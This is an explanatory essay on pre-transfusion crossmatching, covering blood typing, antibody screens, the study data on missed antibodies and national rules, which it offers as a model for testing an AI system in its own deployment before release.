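# Crossmatching as a model for testing AI systems in their own deployments before release

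## What does a crossmatch test that blood typing does not?

A crossmatch is a laboratory test of whether a particular patient can safely receive a particular unit of donated blood. A technician mixes some of the patient's plasma (the liquid part of blood) with red cells from the unit and looks for clumping or bursting. The crossmatch is the last of several checks before a red cell transfusion, after the laboratory has identified the blood groups of patient and donor and searched the patient's plasma for unexpected antibodies. These checks are meant to prevent haemolysis, the destruction of red cells, which can be fatal when the blood is badly mismatched.

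Sandler and Abedalthagafi (2009), in *Historic milestones in the evolution of the crossmatch*, credit the idea of crossmatching to the Chicago pathologist Ludwig Hektoen in 1907 and its first recorded use to Ottenberg, who in 1908 mixed the blood of a wife and her husband, saw no haemolysis, and then transfused the husband directly from the wife for 17 minutes. They also describe the test's decline as better antibody searches, and then computer checks, took over much of its role.

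An AI system usually comes with scores on general tests, and whoever deploys it has to decide whether those scores are enough or whether to test it again where it will run. Transfusion laboratories have faced a similar choice for decades and have data on the results.

### Antigens and antibodies

Red cells carry proteins and sugars on their surfaces that differ between people. A structure that an antibody can bind is called an antigen. The official registry of the International Society of Blood Transfusion (ISBT) listed 49 blood group systems and 400 antigens in 2026. Routine typing covers three of these antigens: A and B from the ABO system, and D from the Rh system. A person is RhD-positive if their red cells carry D and RhD-negative if they don't.

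Group A cells carry the A antigen, group B cells the B antigen, AB cells both and O cells neither. ABO matters most because people have antibodies against whichever of the two antigens they lack, even if they have never received blood. People start producing these antibodies at four to six months of age, and production peaks at around ten years, according to Sahni, Sweeney and colleagues (2025) in *Hemolytic Transfusion Reaction Due to Anti-A1 Antibody During Pregnancy*. It is less clear what triggers production, and *Mechanisms of Formation of Antibodies against Blood Group Antigens* covers the dispute over whether microbes play any part. In people of group A or B, these natural antibodies are mostly IgM, a large molecule that can hold several red cells together. IgM can also activate complement, a set of plasma proteins that burst cells. A group A patient who receives group B blood therefore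 already has the antibodies to destroy it.

Most other blood group antibodies develop later in life. When a transfusion or pregnancy exposes someone to an antigen that their own cells lack, their immune system may make an alloantibody, usually of the smaller IgG type. For example, an RhD-negative person normally has no anti-D until such an exposure. StatPearls (2024), a medical reference work, reports that 2% to 4% of people have unexpected alloantibodies.

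The distinction between natural and acquired antibodies is somewhat unclear. Sahni and colleagues call ABO the only system with natural antibodies, which seems too strong. In *Pathology Consultation on Electronic Crossmatch* (2014), Mazepa, Raval and Park describe a 55-year-old woman, twice pregnant but never transfused, who had an antibody to the M antigen that they thought was probably natural.

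### One patient and one unit

*Hemolytic Disease of the Fetus and Newborn Caused by Maternal Alloanti-Fy(a)* (Robins, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) describes a 29-year-old woman in Chennai, 38 weeks pregnant, whose doctors asked the blood centre for red cells before a planned caesarean. Her case is useful for following the sequence, partly because her laboratory did the steps out of the usual order.

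A laboratory types the patient's blood before crossmatching it. *Guidelines for transfusion and immunohaematology laboratory practice* (2025), from the Australian and New Zealand transfusion society (ANZSBT), requires two tests for the ABO group, and their results must agree. For the forward group, the technician mixes the patient's red cells with reagents that contain anti-A and anti-B. For the reverse group, the technician mixes the patient's plasma with reagent cells of groups A1 and B. If the patient is group A, the red cells should clump with anti-A, and the plasma should clump the B cells but not the A1 cells. A further reagent, anti-D, determines the RhD type. The Chennai patient was A RhD-positive. If the refrigerator holds a unit from a donor who is also A RhD-positive, the two match on typing alone.

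The technician then screens for antibodies by incubating the patient's plasma with two or more reagent red cells. These cells come from group O donors, so the patient's natural anti-A or anti-B has nothing to bind. ANZSBT requires the cells, between them, to carry 17 listed antigens from the Rh, Kell, Duffy, Kidd, MNS and Lewis systems. A reaction means the plasma contains an antibody to something on the cells, and a larger panel of cells then helps identify the antibody.

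In Chennai, the staff did the crossmatch before the antibody screen, and the result was incompatible. They then ran a screen and an 11-cell panel. The patient's plasma reacted with six of the eleven cells, in a pattern that fitted anti-Fy(a), an antibody to an antigen of the Duffy system. Her own red cells lacked Fy(a) but the father's carried it, so an earlier pregnancy is a likely source. The antibody also did some harm to the newborn. It had coated the baby's red cells, and the baby needed two rounds of light treatment for jaundice.

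The staff tested six units before they found a compatible one, close to the expected number. Robins and colleagues cite a prevalence of 87.4% for Fy(a) in the Indian population, so only about one unit in eight lacks it, whatever the ABO and RhD type. Finding one by trial and error takes eight units on average. A unit matched only on ABO and RhD would therefore have had about a seven in eight chance of being incompatible with this patient.

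The case is weaker evidence for the crossmatch itself. Fy(a) is one of the 17 antigens on ANZSBT's list, so a screen at the start would very probably have found the antibody, and the staff could have gone straight to Fy(a)-negative units.

A crossmatch can find antibodies to low-incidence antigens even after a clean screen. Few people carry these antigens, and screening cells often lack them. Kp(a), from the Kell system, and Wr(a) are both missing from ANZSBT's list. A patient with anti-Kp(a) can pass the screen and then react with the occasional unit that carries Kp(a). *Anti-Kpa antibody* (Quintero Santacruz, 2026) describes this antibody as rare, hard to detect in routine testing and capable of causing haemolysis. ANZSBT classes it as rarely significant, and both descriptions can be right because an antibody that is usually harmless may still occasionally destroy red cells.

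Which antigens count as low-incidence depends on the population. *Safety issues related to the electronic cross-matching of blood in mainland China* reports six incompatible crossmatches among 40,228 samples that had passed typing and screening, all caused by antibodies to Mur, an MNS antigen. The Chennai laboratory used a screening set made for Asia, which included a cell carrying Mi(a), an antigen related to Mur.

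People with the same ABO type can also belong to different subgroups. About a fifth of group A people of European descent belong to a weaker subgroup, mostly A2, and some of them make an antibody to the A1 antigen that most group A donors carry. Sahni and colleagues describe a pregnant woman with sickle cell disease who typed as group A and had a negative antibody screen. After two units of group A cells, her haemoglobin rose to 8.6 g/dL but then fell to 4.7, and the laboratory recovered anti-A1 from her red cells. A caesarean in between presumably caused some of the fall, but Sahni and colleagues attribute the haemolysis to the antibody.

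Group O screening cells carry no A antigen, so a screen using them could not have revealed anti-A1. It is uncertain whether a crossmatch would have, because Sahni and colleagues do not report which form was done before the transfusion, and the antibody may have been too weak to detect until the transfused cells stimulated it.

A little notation helps here. Write *U* for the set of antigens on the unit's red cells and *R* for the set of antigens that the recipient's antibodies can bind. The pair is incompatible when the two sets overlap:

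*U* ∩ *R* ≠ ∅

ABO typing shows whether the donor's and recipient's blood are compatible for the A and B antigens. The antibody screen shows whether the recipient has antibodies to any antigen on the reagent cells, regardless of which donor unit is chosen. The crossmatch checks directly whether the recipient's antibodies react with the donor's cells, and the technician doesn't need to know which antigen is responsible. It can therefore detect an incompatibility involving an antigen that neither the typing reagents nor the screening cells cover.

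For any one antigen, a crossmatch may be a weaker test than an antibody screen. Someone who inherits an antigen from both parents carries more of it on each red cell than someone who inherits it from one, and a weak antibody may react only with the cells that carry more. For this reason, ANZSBT requires screening cells for the Duffy and Kidd antigens to have this double dose. The donor of a given unit may have only a single dose, so a screen can detect an antibody that a crossmatch against that unit would miss. Sandler and Abedalthagafi judge that over the past half century the screen has become more effective than the crossmatch at revealing potential incompatibility.

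### Major and minor crossmatch

The crossmatch in Chennai tested only the recipient's plasma against the donor's red cells. This is the major crossmatch, and from here on "crossmatch" alone means this test. The minor crossmatch tests the donor's plasma against the recipient's red cells, to find antibodies that the donor might pass on.

Hektoen's 1907 proposal covered both the major and the minor crossmatch. Sandler and Abedalthagafi note that by 1958 the first American standards for transfusion services required the major crossmatch and left the minor one optional. Nance, Hsu and colleagues explain in *Platelet matching for alloimmunized patients* (2004) that laboratories replaced the minor crossmatch with routine antibody screening of donors. Once a blood service has checked a donation for antibodies, testing it against each recipient adds little.

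Volume also matters, because a modern red cell unit contains only a small amount of donor plasma, which the recipient's blood dilutes, whereas whole blood includes all the plasma from the donation. The Chinese study is consistent with this, with no incompatibility in the minor direction.

US regulations still require the minor crossmatch as a fallback when nobody has screened the donor's blood for antibodies, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Computer Crossmatch* (2011). Even for plasma transfusions, where donor antibodies are the main compatibility concern, ANZSBT does not ask for a crossmatch, and the laboratory chooses plasma of a suitable ABO group. For donor antibodies, a general check of the donor and a match by blood group have almost completely replaced testing the donor's blood against the recipient's.

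### Three forms of the crossmatch

Laboratories perform the major crossmatch in two physical forms, and a computer check can stand in for both.

The immediate-spin crossmatch is the quick form of the test. Mazepa and colleagues describe how the technician suspends donor red cells in saline, adds the patient's plasma, mixes them, spins the tube in a centrifuge for 15 to 30 seconds, then resuspends the cells and looks for clumps or haemolysis. There is no incubation, and the test detects only antibodies that link red cells directly. In practice these are IgM, above all anti-A and anti-B, so the test does little more than check ABO compatibility a second time.

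A crossmatch can miss an incompatibility when a very high concentration of antibody prevents clumping (the prozone effect) or when the anti-A or anti-B is too weak to cause it. It can also falsely indicate an incompatibility when cold-reacting antibodies that are harmless in the body produce clumps in the tube, or when red cells stack like coins (rouleaux).

In the antiglobulin crossmatch, the full version of the test, the technician incubates the patient's plasma with the donor's cells at 37 °C so that any IgG has time to attach. This takes about 45 minutes in the tube method that StatPearls describes. IgG molecules are generally too small to pull red cells together, so a coated cell can look just like a clean one. The technician therefore washes away the loose antibody and adds antihuman globulin, a reagent that binds to human IgG. If there is IgG on the donor's cells, the reagent links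 the cells together and they clump. Coombs and colleagues published the method in 1945. Before that, Sandler and Abedalthagafi write, people with earlier transfusions or pregnancies occasionally had haemolytic reactions to blood that had passed the direct test.

This form of crossmatch can reveal anti-Fy(a), anti-Kp(a) or an antibody to an unnamed antigen, if the donor's cells carry the antigen and the plasma contains enough antibody to detect. Alloantibodies fade over the years, and a patient whose antibody has dropped below the detection threshold will pass both the screen and the crossmatch. The transfusion then revives the immune response, and haemolysis follows, often after a delay. As StatPearls defines it, a compatible result means only that the plasma contains no *detectable* antibody to the donor's cells.

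In an electronic crossmatch, software compares the recorded ABO and RhD types of the patient and the unit without mixing samples. It also checks that the records are complete, and it blocks the release or warns the user if the types conflict. FDA generally defines a crossmatch as a test that combines a donor sample with a recipient sample, so the electronic version does not meet the agency's own definition. It detects ABO mismatches and gaps in the records but not an antibody that the screen missed, so FDA warns that it makes safety depend more on the screen and the typing. Like the immediate spin, it may be used only for patients with no clinically significant antibody now or on record. The University of Michigan's blood bank introduced it in 1992, and Mazepa and colleagues report that it has since largely replaced the immediate spin.

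All three forms depend on the tube being labeled correctly. If a nurse draws blood from one patient and labels it with another's name, the laboratory will test the wrong person's blood, even if it makes no mistakes itself. A record of the patient's earlier blood group, or a second sample drawn separately, offers some protection.

### Benchmarks, deployments and the proposed mapping

A benchmark is a fixed, general set of tasks for AI systems with a rule for scoring the answers. Every system faces the same tasks, so buyers can compare scores without running any tests themselves. A deployment is one actual use of a system, including its configuration, tools, users, inputs, workflow and human oversight. Two hospitals that license the same model therefore have two deployments. A deployment-specific test runs the exact system due for release, with inputs and conditions from the setting where it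 will operate.

Blood banks already do something like this for their electronic crossmatch software. FDA expects each establishment to validate the electronic crossmatch on site, with the same hardware, software, written procedures and staff that will do the routine work, and in a partition separate from live patient records. The staff should test ordinary cases and dangerous ones, such as an attempt to release ABO-incompatible blood. This software follows fixed decision rules, so it is simpler to validate than a system that has learned its behaviour from data.

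Suppose a hospital wants an AI system to draft discharge summaries on its cardiology ward. The system scores high on a medical benchmark, but it tends to read "MS" as multiple sclerosis, and the ward's doctors use "MS" for mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. Someone who checks the ward's notes against a list of known hazards, such as scanned pages or mixed languages, will find the problem if the list includes ambiguous abbreviations. Otherwise, the problem will probably surface only when someone runs the system on the ward's notes.

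The table pairs the steps in that example with those in transfusion. No published work appears to draw this comparison, so each row is a proposal that needs testing.

| Transfusion | Proposed AI counterpart | Role in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Donor unit | AI system | What someone else supplies |
| Recipient | Deployment | Where it has to work |
| Blood group | Benchmark score | General information, available before the two meet |
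| Antibody screen | Check of the deployment against known hazards | A search of the receiving side for listed problems |
| Crossmatch | Deployment-specific test | A trial of the actual pair |

Incompatibility is a property of the pair, not of either member alone. The Fy(a)-positive units in Chennai would have suited most other recipients of the right ABO and RhD type, and the patient could safely have received the one unit in eight that lacked the antigen. Similarly, the system on the invented ward might work well in a neurology clinic, where "MS" means multiple sclerosis, and another system might read the cardiologists' notes correctly.

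## How often does the crossmatch catch what typing and screening missed?

If a patient has passed the antibody screen, an antiglobulin crossmatch prevents perhaps one haemolytic reaction per million transfusions. The test is positive far more often, for between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 65 units in two large studies, but almost all of those positive results are harmless.

A study of the crossmatch can count three things: reactive tests, in which the donor's cells clump or burst; reactive tests caused by a real antibody, which binds an antigen on those cells; and real antibodies that would harm the patient by destroying the cells after the transfusion. Each count is much smaller than the one before, so the crossmatch can look valuable or useless depending on which one a study reports. If the mapping to AI holds, a test of the discharge-summary system on its ward needs three corresponding counts: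 drafts that a reviewer flags, flagged drafts that are wrong, and wrong drafts that would have hurt someone.

### Type and screen

In the 1970s, hospitals routinely crossmatched two units of blood before operations that seldom needed any. The alternative was "type and screen", in which the laboratory determines the patient's blood group and runs the antibody screen but reserves no blood. If the screen is negative and the patient later needs blood, the laboratory issues units of the right group after a quick check.

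Boral and Henry (1977) tested this idea on a year of their own laboratory's work. Among 12,848 blood specimens from 1975, screening and crossmatching together revealed 283 antibodies in 247 patients. The screening cells detected 96.11% of these and missed 11. Boral and Henry estimated that type and screen was 99.99% effective in preventing incompatible transfusions.

The second figure is higher partly because a missed antibody matters only if the donor unit carries the matching antigen. Eleven missed antibodies in 12,848 specimens is 0.086%. That rate would fall to 0.01% if about 12% of units, on average, carried the matching antigen, which is plausible for a mix of rare and fairly common antigens.

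The 99.99% includes the patients who had no antibody to find, about 98% of the total, so a hospital that skipped the screen would still score at least 98% on the same measure. The 96.11% is a better guide to how well the screen works, and the 99.99% is a better guide to how an average patient would fare. Neither figure measures how many patients would have become ill.

### Giving the blood first and crossmatching afterwards

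When a crossmatch reacts, the laboratory normally withholds the unit, so nobody learns whether it would have done any harm. Heddle, O'Hoski and colleagues (1992) avoided this problem in *A prospective study to determine the safety of omitting the antiglobulin crossmatch*. If a patient's antibody screen was negative, the laboratory issued blood without an antiglobulin crossmatch and ran the crossmatch after the transfusion. The team also monitored the patients for haemolysis through symptoms and blood tests.

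Over two years, 9,128 patients entered the study and 8,936 of them had a negative screen. Of these, 2,404 received a total of 10,899 units. The late crossmatch was incompatible for 168 units, or 1.5%. Those units had gone to 119 patients in 130 transfusion episodes, where an episode means everything a patient received within 24 hours.

Of the 130 episodes, 103 were laboratory false positives and 27 were due to an IgG antibody. None of the patients who received the incompatible blood showed signs of haemolysis, even when the antibody was real. Heddle and colleagues concluded that laboratories could safely omit the antiglobulin crossmatch after a negative screen.

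This study has the most informative design of those discussed here because it tracks what happened to the patients who received the reactive units. A crossmatch before transfusion would have flagged 168 units and interrupted the care of 119 people without preventing any detectable haemolysis.

Some unexplained reactions may be worth taking seriously, though. Mazepa and colleagues cite a study of patients whose antibody tests had given nonspecific reactions, which laboratories often call a nuisance. Later testing found a clinically significant antibody in 15% of the repeat samples. Some of the early reactions may have come from antibodies that were just appearing or had almost faded.

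### What a count of zero can rule out

Heddle's team saw no haemolysis, but a rare event may not occur in a small study. The rule of three gives a quick estimate of how large the risk could still be.

Suppose each unit has the same small probability *p* of causing a reaction that a crossmatch would have prevented, and that units are independent of each other. The probability of no reactions in *n* units is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a result of zero would happen only 5% of the time:

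(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

For Heddle's 10,899 units, the upper bound on the risk is 3/10,899, or about 1 in 3,600, so the study alone can't rule out a risk that high. If the true risk is one in a million, a study this large has only about a 1% chance of including even one case. Lowering the upper bound to one in a million would take three million transfusions without a reaction.

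Even 1 in 3,600 is a little optimistic, because the units were not independent. Several units often went to the same patient, who had the same antibodies each time. Counting the 2,404 patients instead gives a bound of about 1 in 800 per patient.

The bound is looser still for the probability that a real antibody causes harm, which matters most to a technician looking at a reactive tube. With only 27 episodes, the approximation is rougher, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of about 10%. Heddle's results are therefore compatible with one in ten of these IgG antibodies causing haemolysis.

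The same arithmetic applies directly to an AI system. If a hospital checks 300 discharge summaries drafted by the system and finds no dangerous errors, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as 1 in 100.

### How many alarms for each antibody?

Germany and Austria require an antiglobulin crossmatch for every patient due to receive red cells, even after a negative screen. Because of this rule, *Coombs’ crossmatch after negative antibody screening* (Lange, Selleng and colleagues, 2010) could draw on a much larger set of results, the 312,275 crossmatches found in eight years of records at the University of Greifswald.

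During that time, the laboratory switched from the tube test, in which a technician judges by eye whether the cells have clumped, to microcolumns, which trap clumped cells during spinning and let single cells through. The column method gave a reactive result in 0.25% of crossmatches, five times the 0.05% for tubes.

| Method at Greifswald | Crossmatches | Reactive results (approximate) | Alloantibodies, excluding anti-A1 | Other reactive results per alloantibody |
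|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tube | 105,647 | 53 | 5 | about 10 |
| Microcolumn | 206,628 | 517 | 5 | about 100 |

The last column is calculated from the percentages and counts that Lange and colleagues report. With microcolumns, the laboratory had to deal with about a hundred other reactive results for every alloantibody it found. It found no more alloantibodies per crossmatch than with tubes. The rate was lower, at 0.002% against 0.005%, although a difference that small could easily be chance.

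The laboratory changed its antibody screen as well as its crossmatch, so this is not a clean comparison of two crossmatch methods. It used tubes for both tests in the first period and columns for both in the second, and partway through the second period it went from two screening cells to three. A better screen leaves less for the crossmatch to find. After the change to three cells, 126,333 crossmatches found only two alloantibodies, an anti-P1 and an anti-M, and Lange and colleagues considered both of minor clinical relevance. By the rule of three, that screen could still have missed a more important alloantibody in up to about 1 in 42,000 crossmatches.

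Leaving out anti-A1 also makes the crossmatch look a bit worse. Group O screening cells can't reveal this antibody, which Sahni and colleagues blamed for their patient's haemolysis. Any anti-A1 reactions at Greifswald are among the "other" results in the table. Most anti-A1 is harmless, but not all of those results were strictly false alarms.

Heddle's crossmatches reacted 6 to 30 times as often as Lange's, and a larger share of the reactions were caused by an antibody. Heddle's 27 episodes involved any IgG antibody, while Lange's ten findings were specific alloantibodies, so the two counts are not fully comparable. Even so, such a wide gap suggests that the number of reactive tests depends at least as much on the laboratory's technique as on the danger to its patients.

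The number of alarms per antibody also depends on who gets tested. *Serological and Clinical Evaluation of Incompatible Crossmatches Encountered in Pre-transfusion Testing* (Badoni, Kusum and Raturi, 2026) reports that 46 of 34,631 crossmatches at a hospital in northern India were incompatible. Alloantibodies caused 24 of these, autoantibodies (which bind the patient's own cells) caused 16, and daratumumab, a cancer drug that interferes with the test, caused 6. If only alloantibodies count as correct alarms, the positive predictive value, or share of alarms that are correct, was 52% at this hospital and about 1% for microcolumns at Greifswald.

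The results differ mainly because Badoni and colleagues studied all patients, while Lange's patients had already passed a screen. All 46 of the Indian patients also tested positive for antibodies in the indirect Coombs test, the method behind the antibody screen, so a screen would have caught them too. A good screen would already have found most of the alloantibodies that a crossmatch detects. Under the proposed mapping, a deployment-specific test should likewise find fewer real faults per alarm if someone has already checked the site carefully for known hazards.

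### Running both tests on everyone

Running both the screen and the crossmatch on every patient also shows what the crossmatch adds. *A multicenter prospective observational study on the use of type and screen* (Mathur, Jindal and colleagues, 2022) did this for 21,842 patients at six Indian blood centres. The crossmatch was incompatible for 148 patients, and the screen had been positive for 142 of them. Type and screen alone would have missed the other six.

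Disagreements in the other direction were far more common. The screen was positive for 118 patients whose crossmatch was compatible. Some of these may also have been false positives, but a patient with a real antibody can pass a crossmatch because the unit tested happens to lack the antigen, and the next unit might carry it.

Six patients out of 21,842 is 0.027%. Mathur and colleagues put the risk of dropping the antiglobulin crossmatch at 0.009%, or two patients, so they presumably didn't consider all six results dangerous. Both figures are rates of laboratory incompatibility, not haemolysis.

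Two other Indian studies, one about twice as large and one much smaller, found no disagreement of this kind. Pathak, Chandrashekhar and Wankhede (2011), in *Type and screen policy in the blood bank*, reported no incompatible crossmatch among 61,305 units tested for patients with a negative screen at a Delhi hospital. Baiju, Rafi and colleagues (2023), in *Is It Time to Switch from Conventional Coombs Crossmatching to the Type*, found none among 1,494 patients in Kerala. Both papers describe type and screen as 100% safe.

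That conclusion is too strong, especially for the Kerala study, whose upper bound on the miss rate is about 1 in 500. Baiju and colleagues cite earlier estimates that a negative screen misses a clinically significant antibody in 1 to 4 patients per 10,000. At that rate, 1,494 patients would include fewer than one such case on average, so finding none is very weak evidence for the conclusion.

The Delhi study has a much tighter bound, about 1 in 20,000 units, but its count of zero is suspicious. The hospital used gel columns, and at the Greifswald rate it should have seen about 150 reactive crossmatches, nearly all of them harmless. Perhaps the staff resolved these reactions before recording a result, or their reagents and patients were very different from Greifswald's. Pathak and colleagues found antibodies in only 0.15% of patients, whereas 2.1% of screens were positive in Heddle's study,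 so there were also fewer antibodies to miss. One of the three authors worked for Bio-Rad Laboratories, which sells blood-testing products.

These results also depend on which antigens the screening cells carry, as the anti-Mur cases in *Safety issues related to the electronic cross-matching of blood in mainland China* illustrate.

### From antibodies to harmed patients

No single hospital performs enough transfusions to measure a risk near one in a million, so estimates of actual harm combine what laboratories know about rare antigens with national reports of transfusion reactions.

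Garratty (2002), in *Screening for RBC antibodies*, considered whether manufacturers should add low-incidence antigens such as Kp(a) and Wr(a) to their screening cells, which US rules don't require but some customers had requested. Garratty estimated that leaving them out leads to a clinically significant haemolytic reaction in about 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 1 million transfusions, and thought the data did not justify the effort and expense of adding them. *Haemolytic Transfusion Reactions HTR* (2025), from SHOT, the UK scheme that collects reports of harm from transfusion, calls this an acknowledged but small risk of omitting the antiglobulin crossmatch. Its figure comes from Garratty, not from a second measurement.

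Haemovigilance, the routine reporting of transfusion harms, provides a more independent check. Reports from four countries between 2006 and 2022 describe 255 acute haemolytic reactions and 385 delayed ones. Antibodies to low-incidence antigens caused 32 of the acute reactions but only 1.6% of the delayed ones. Anti-Wr(a) was involved in 19 of those 32 acute reactions, and it probably caused one patient's death. The overall risk from undetected antibodies to low-incidence antigens is about one reaction per million red cell transfusions, at the low end of Garratty's range.

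The true figure could be somewhat higher. Nobody identified the antibody in about 60% of the acute reactions. If low-incidence antigens caused the same share of these as of the identified reactions, the number of acute cases they caused would be about two and a half times as large. If they caused all of the unidentified reactions, the number would be nearly six times as large, or roughly one reaction in 170,000 transfusions. Hospitals also fail to report some reactions. The four countries' rates for all haemolytic reactions ranged from 0.75 to 4.46 per 100,000 units, and differences between patients seem unlikely to explain all of that variation.

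A physical crossmatch would have stopped a fatal transfusion in Norway. A 91-year-old woman needed blood after surgery for a broken hip. Her antibody screen was negative, so the hospital issued two units by electronic crossmatch. She became ill halfway through the second unit, her kidneys failed, and she died about 90 hours later. When the laboratory tested her pre-transfusion sample against that unit, both the antiglobulin crossmatch and the quicker immediate-spin crossmatch gave the strongest reaction on the scale. She had an antibody to Wr(a), an antigen that few people carry, and the donor was one of them.

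Cases like this are rare even among people who receive Wr(a)-incompatible blood. Anti-Wr(a) is fairly common, but only about 1 in 1,000 British people carry the antigen. Estimates of how often a patient with the antibody receives blood with the antigen range from 1 in 10,700 units to 1 in 150,000 transfusions. Even if anti-Wr(a) caused all the one-per-million reactions, at most about one in seven of these incompatible transfusions would have led to a recorded reaction, and possibly only one in ninety.

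Mazepa and colleagues describe a similar gap in a different group of patients, nearly 400 people with autoimmune haemolytic anaemia or a type of antibody that is usually harmless. These patients had more than 800 full crossmatches. They received units that the crossmatch had marked incompatible, and their records showed no adverse events. A review of records could easily miss mild haemolysis, particularly in patients whose own disease already destroys red cells, but it would be less likely to miss severe reactions.

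Antibodies to low-incidence antigens also cause only a small share of the haemolytic reactions from non-ABO antibodies. Espinosa (2024), in *Haemolytic transfusion reactions caused by non‐ABO red cell antibodies*, puts the risk of any such reaction in Norway at 1 in 47,000 transfusions. If the four-country estimate applies there, low-incidence antigens account for about one in twenty of these reactions.

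The latest British figures support this. Tomlinson, Danaee and colleagues (2026), in *Haemolytic Transfusion Reactions (HTR)*, count 59 reactions reported to SHOT in 2025, 10 of them acute. Anti-Wr(a) caused one of the acute reactions. The screen missed it because the screening cells lacked the antigen, but an antiglobulin crossmatch would probably have caught it. In six of the 59 cases, the hospital gave a patient with a known antibody blood carrying the antigen because nobody had passed on or looked up the record in time. Many of the 33 delayed reactions involved old, faded antibodies, which a crossmatch would often have missed too. Checking the patient's history would probably have prevented more reactions that year than crossmatching everyone with a negative screen.

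Putting the Greifswald rates together with the four-country estimate gives a rough idea of what a laboratory would get from a million antiglobulin crossmatches after a negative screen:

| Count per million crossmatches | Tube | Microcolumn |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive tests | about 500 | about 2,500 |
| Alloantibodies, excluding anti-A1 | about 47 | about 24 |
| Haemolytic reactions prevented | about 1 | about 1 |

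The bottom row assumes that the crossmatch catches every dangerous antibody, so it is slightly optimistic. The laboratory has to weigh preventing that one reaction against the time spent on the tests and on investigating the alarms. Baiju and colleagues found that testing took an average of 33 minutes with the full crossmatch and 23.8 minutes with type and screen, with no significant difference in cost. Their patients were having planned operations and could wait. For someone bleeding heavily, nine extra minutes without blood may well be more dangerous than a one-in-a-million chance of a reaction.

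## Which patients still need the full crossmatch?

Where laboratories can use the electronic crossmatch, the full antiglobulin crossmatch is mainly for patients who have or once had a clinically significant antibody, or whose test results leave some doubt. Germany and Austria require it for everyone. The case for testing the actual donor and recipient together is much stronger in kidney transplantation, where most kidneys transplanted despite a positive crossmatch failed immediately.

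### Who qualifies for the electronic crossmatch

The conditions are similar in most published rules. Lange (2011), in *Relevanz der prätransfusionellen Anti-Human-Globulin-Kreuzprobe bei unauffälligem Antikörpersuchtest*, the doctoral thesis behind the Greifswald study, lists them:

- The laboratory has at least two ABO and RhD results for the patient that agree, and one of them comes from the current sample.
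- The current antibody screen is negative.
- The patient has no record of an unexpected antibody.
- The laboratory has validated its software, which must block ABO-incompatible units, and uses barcodes on wristbands, samples and units.

Typing twice mainly guards against mislabeled tubes, so FDA prefers two separately drawn samples. If there is only one sample, a different technologist can repeat the test, or the same technologist can repeat it with different reagents, but that protects only against laboratory errors.

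A patient who fails any of these conditions needs a physical crossmatch. One example is a patient whose blood group seems to have changed after a stem cell transplant. Newborns also fail, because they lack their own anti-A and anti-B, so the reverse group can't confirm the forward group.

Swiss laboratories use type and screen as their standard method. For a patient with a relevant antibody, past or present, Blutspende SRK Schweiz's *Transfusionsmedizinische Laboruntersuchungen an Patientenproben* (2026) requires both antigen-negative units and a crossmatch. If the antibody is to a low-incidence antigen, the laboratory should release the unit on the basis of a negative crossmatch. *Serological best practices* (Leung, Price and Clarke, 2025) gives similar advice for Canada on antibodies to Mi(a) and its relatives. Reagents for typing donors are hard to get, nearly all donors lack the antigen,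 and a crossmatch shows whether the patient's antibody reacts with the particular unit.

Some patients with antibodies don't need the full crossmatch. RhD-negative women often receive an injection of anti-D during pregnancy to stop them from making their own, and the screen detects it. The Swiss rules still allow blood to be released by type and screen if the laboratory has ruled out other relevant antibodies.

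Patients who don't meet the conditions may have to wait for blood. According to *Substantial international variation in the cost of blood group and save*, crossmatched blood takes about 45 to 60 minutes to arrive when a patient who has had only a type and screen unexpectedly needs it. Lange cites a British hospital that linked its blood refrigerators to the laboratory's computer and cut the time between request and receipt from 24 minutes to one.

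The electronic method has a good record on ABO errors. The University of Michigan reported no ABO-incompatible transfusion in 138,000 electronic crossmatches, which by the rule of three puts the risk below about 1 in 46,000. That figure doesn't include the risk from antibodies that the screen missed.

### Countries that crossmatch everyone

Germany still requires laboratories to do a crossmatch with an antiglobulin test before every red cell transfusion, except in emergencies. The rule is in the *Richtlinie Hämotherapie* (2023), the guideline of the German Medical Association (Bundesärztekammer), and that edition was still in use in 2026. Paul (2026), in *Grundlagen Immunhämatologie*, taught the guideline's list of tests to doctors in March, and Labor Heidrich's *Separates EDTA-Röhrchen für die Blutgruppenserologie* (2026) cited the guideline as binding in July.

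Austria's national standards, the ÖGBT's *Immunhämatologische Untersuchungen bei Patienten* (2015), also require the test before every red cell transfusion. They are more than ten years old and so weaker evidence of what Austrian laboratories must do today.

Both countries also use the crossmatch to catch mix-ups and typing errors. The Bundesärztekammer notes that mix-ups are more common. But German laboratories already have to recheck the ABO and RhD type of every new sample, so the antiglobulin step adds little to catching these errors.

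Lange argued that Germany should allow the electronic crossmatch. Ten crossmatches had revealed a missed alloantibody, but only four of them involved one that could plausibly cause harm, a rate of 1 in 78,069 tests. Three of the four involved anti-K or anti-Jk(a), antibodies to antigens that screening cells normally carry. All three date from before the laboratory switched to a set of three screening cells with a double dose of most of the important antigens.

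Switzerland relies more heavily on the screen than Germany does and has stricter rules for it. Swiss screening cells must carry Kp(a), which is not on the German list, and must have a double dose of ten antigens, while Germany recommends a double dose of eight.

### The Suining study

A screen can also fail when its cells were not designed for the local population. *Safety issues related to the electronic cross-matching of blood in mainland China* reports results from Suining Central Hospital in Sichuan, China, which ran the electronic crossmatch alongside a physical one from 2011 to 2016.

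All the patients were Han Chinese. The staff screened 40,630 patient samples with reagent cells from one Chinese manufacturer, and 247 samples (0.61%) were positive. They excluded these and 155 samples from newborns, which left 40,228 that met the electronic rules. The software found no ABO or RhD conflict in any of them.

The staff then crossmatched the same samples with polybrene, a polymer that makes red cells clump. After the technician neutralises the polybrene, only cells that antibodies hold together stay clumped. This test found the six incompatible samples mentioned earlier, all of which contained anti-Mur.

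The hospital also had screening cells from three other manufacturers, one Chinese and two foreign. None of the four products reliably covered Mur. One maker marked the antigen as uncertain, and the others did not list it. About 7% of Chinese people carry Mur, so roughly one in 14 units given to patients in Suining would carry it. Leung and colleagues report the most common Mur-positive cell type in 6% to 15% of people of Chinese and Southeast Asian ancestry, but only 0.0098% of white people. Screening cells without Mur could therefore work well in Europe but miss antibodies that matter in Sichuan.

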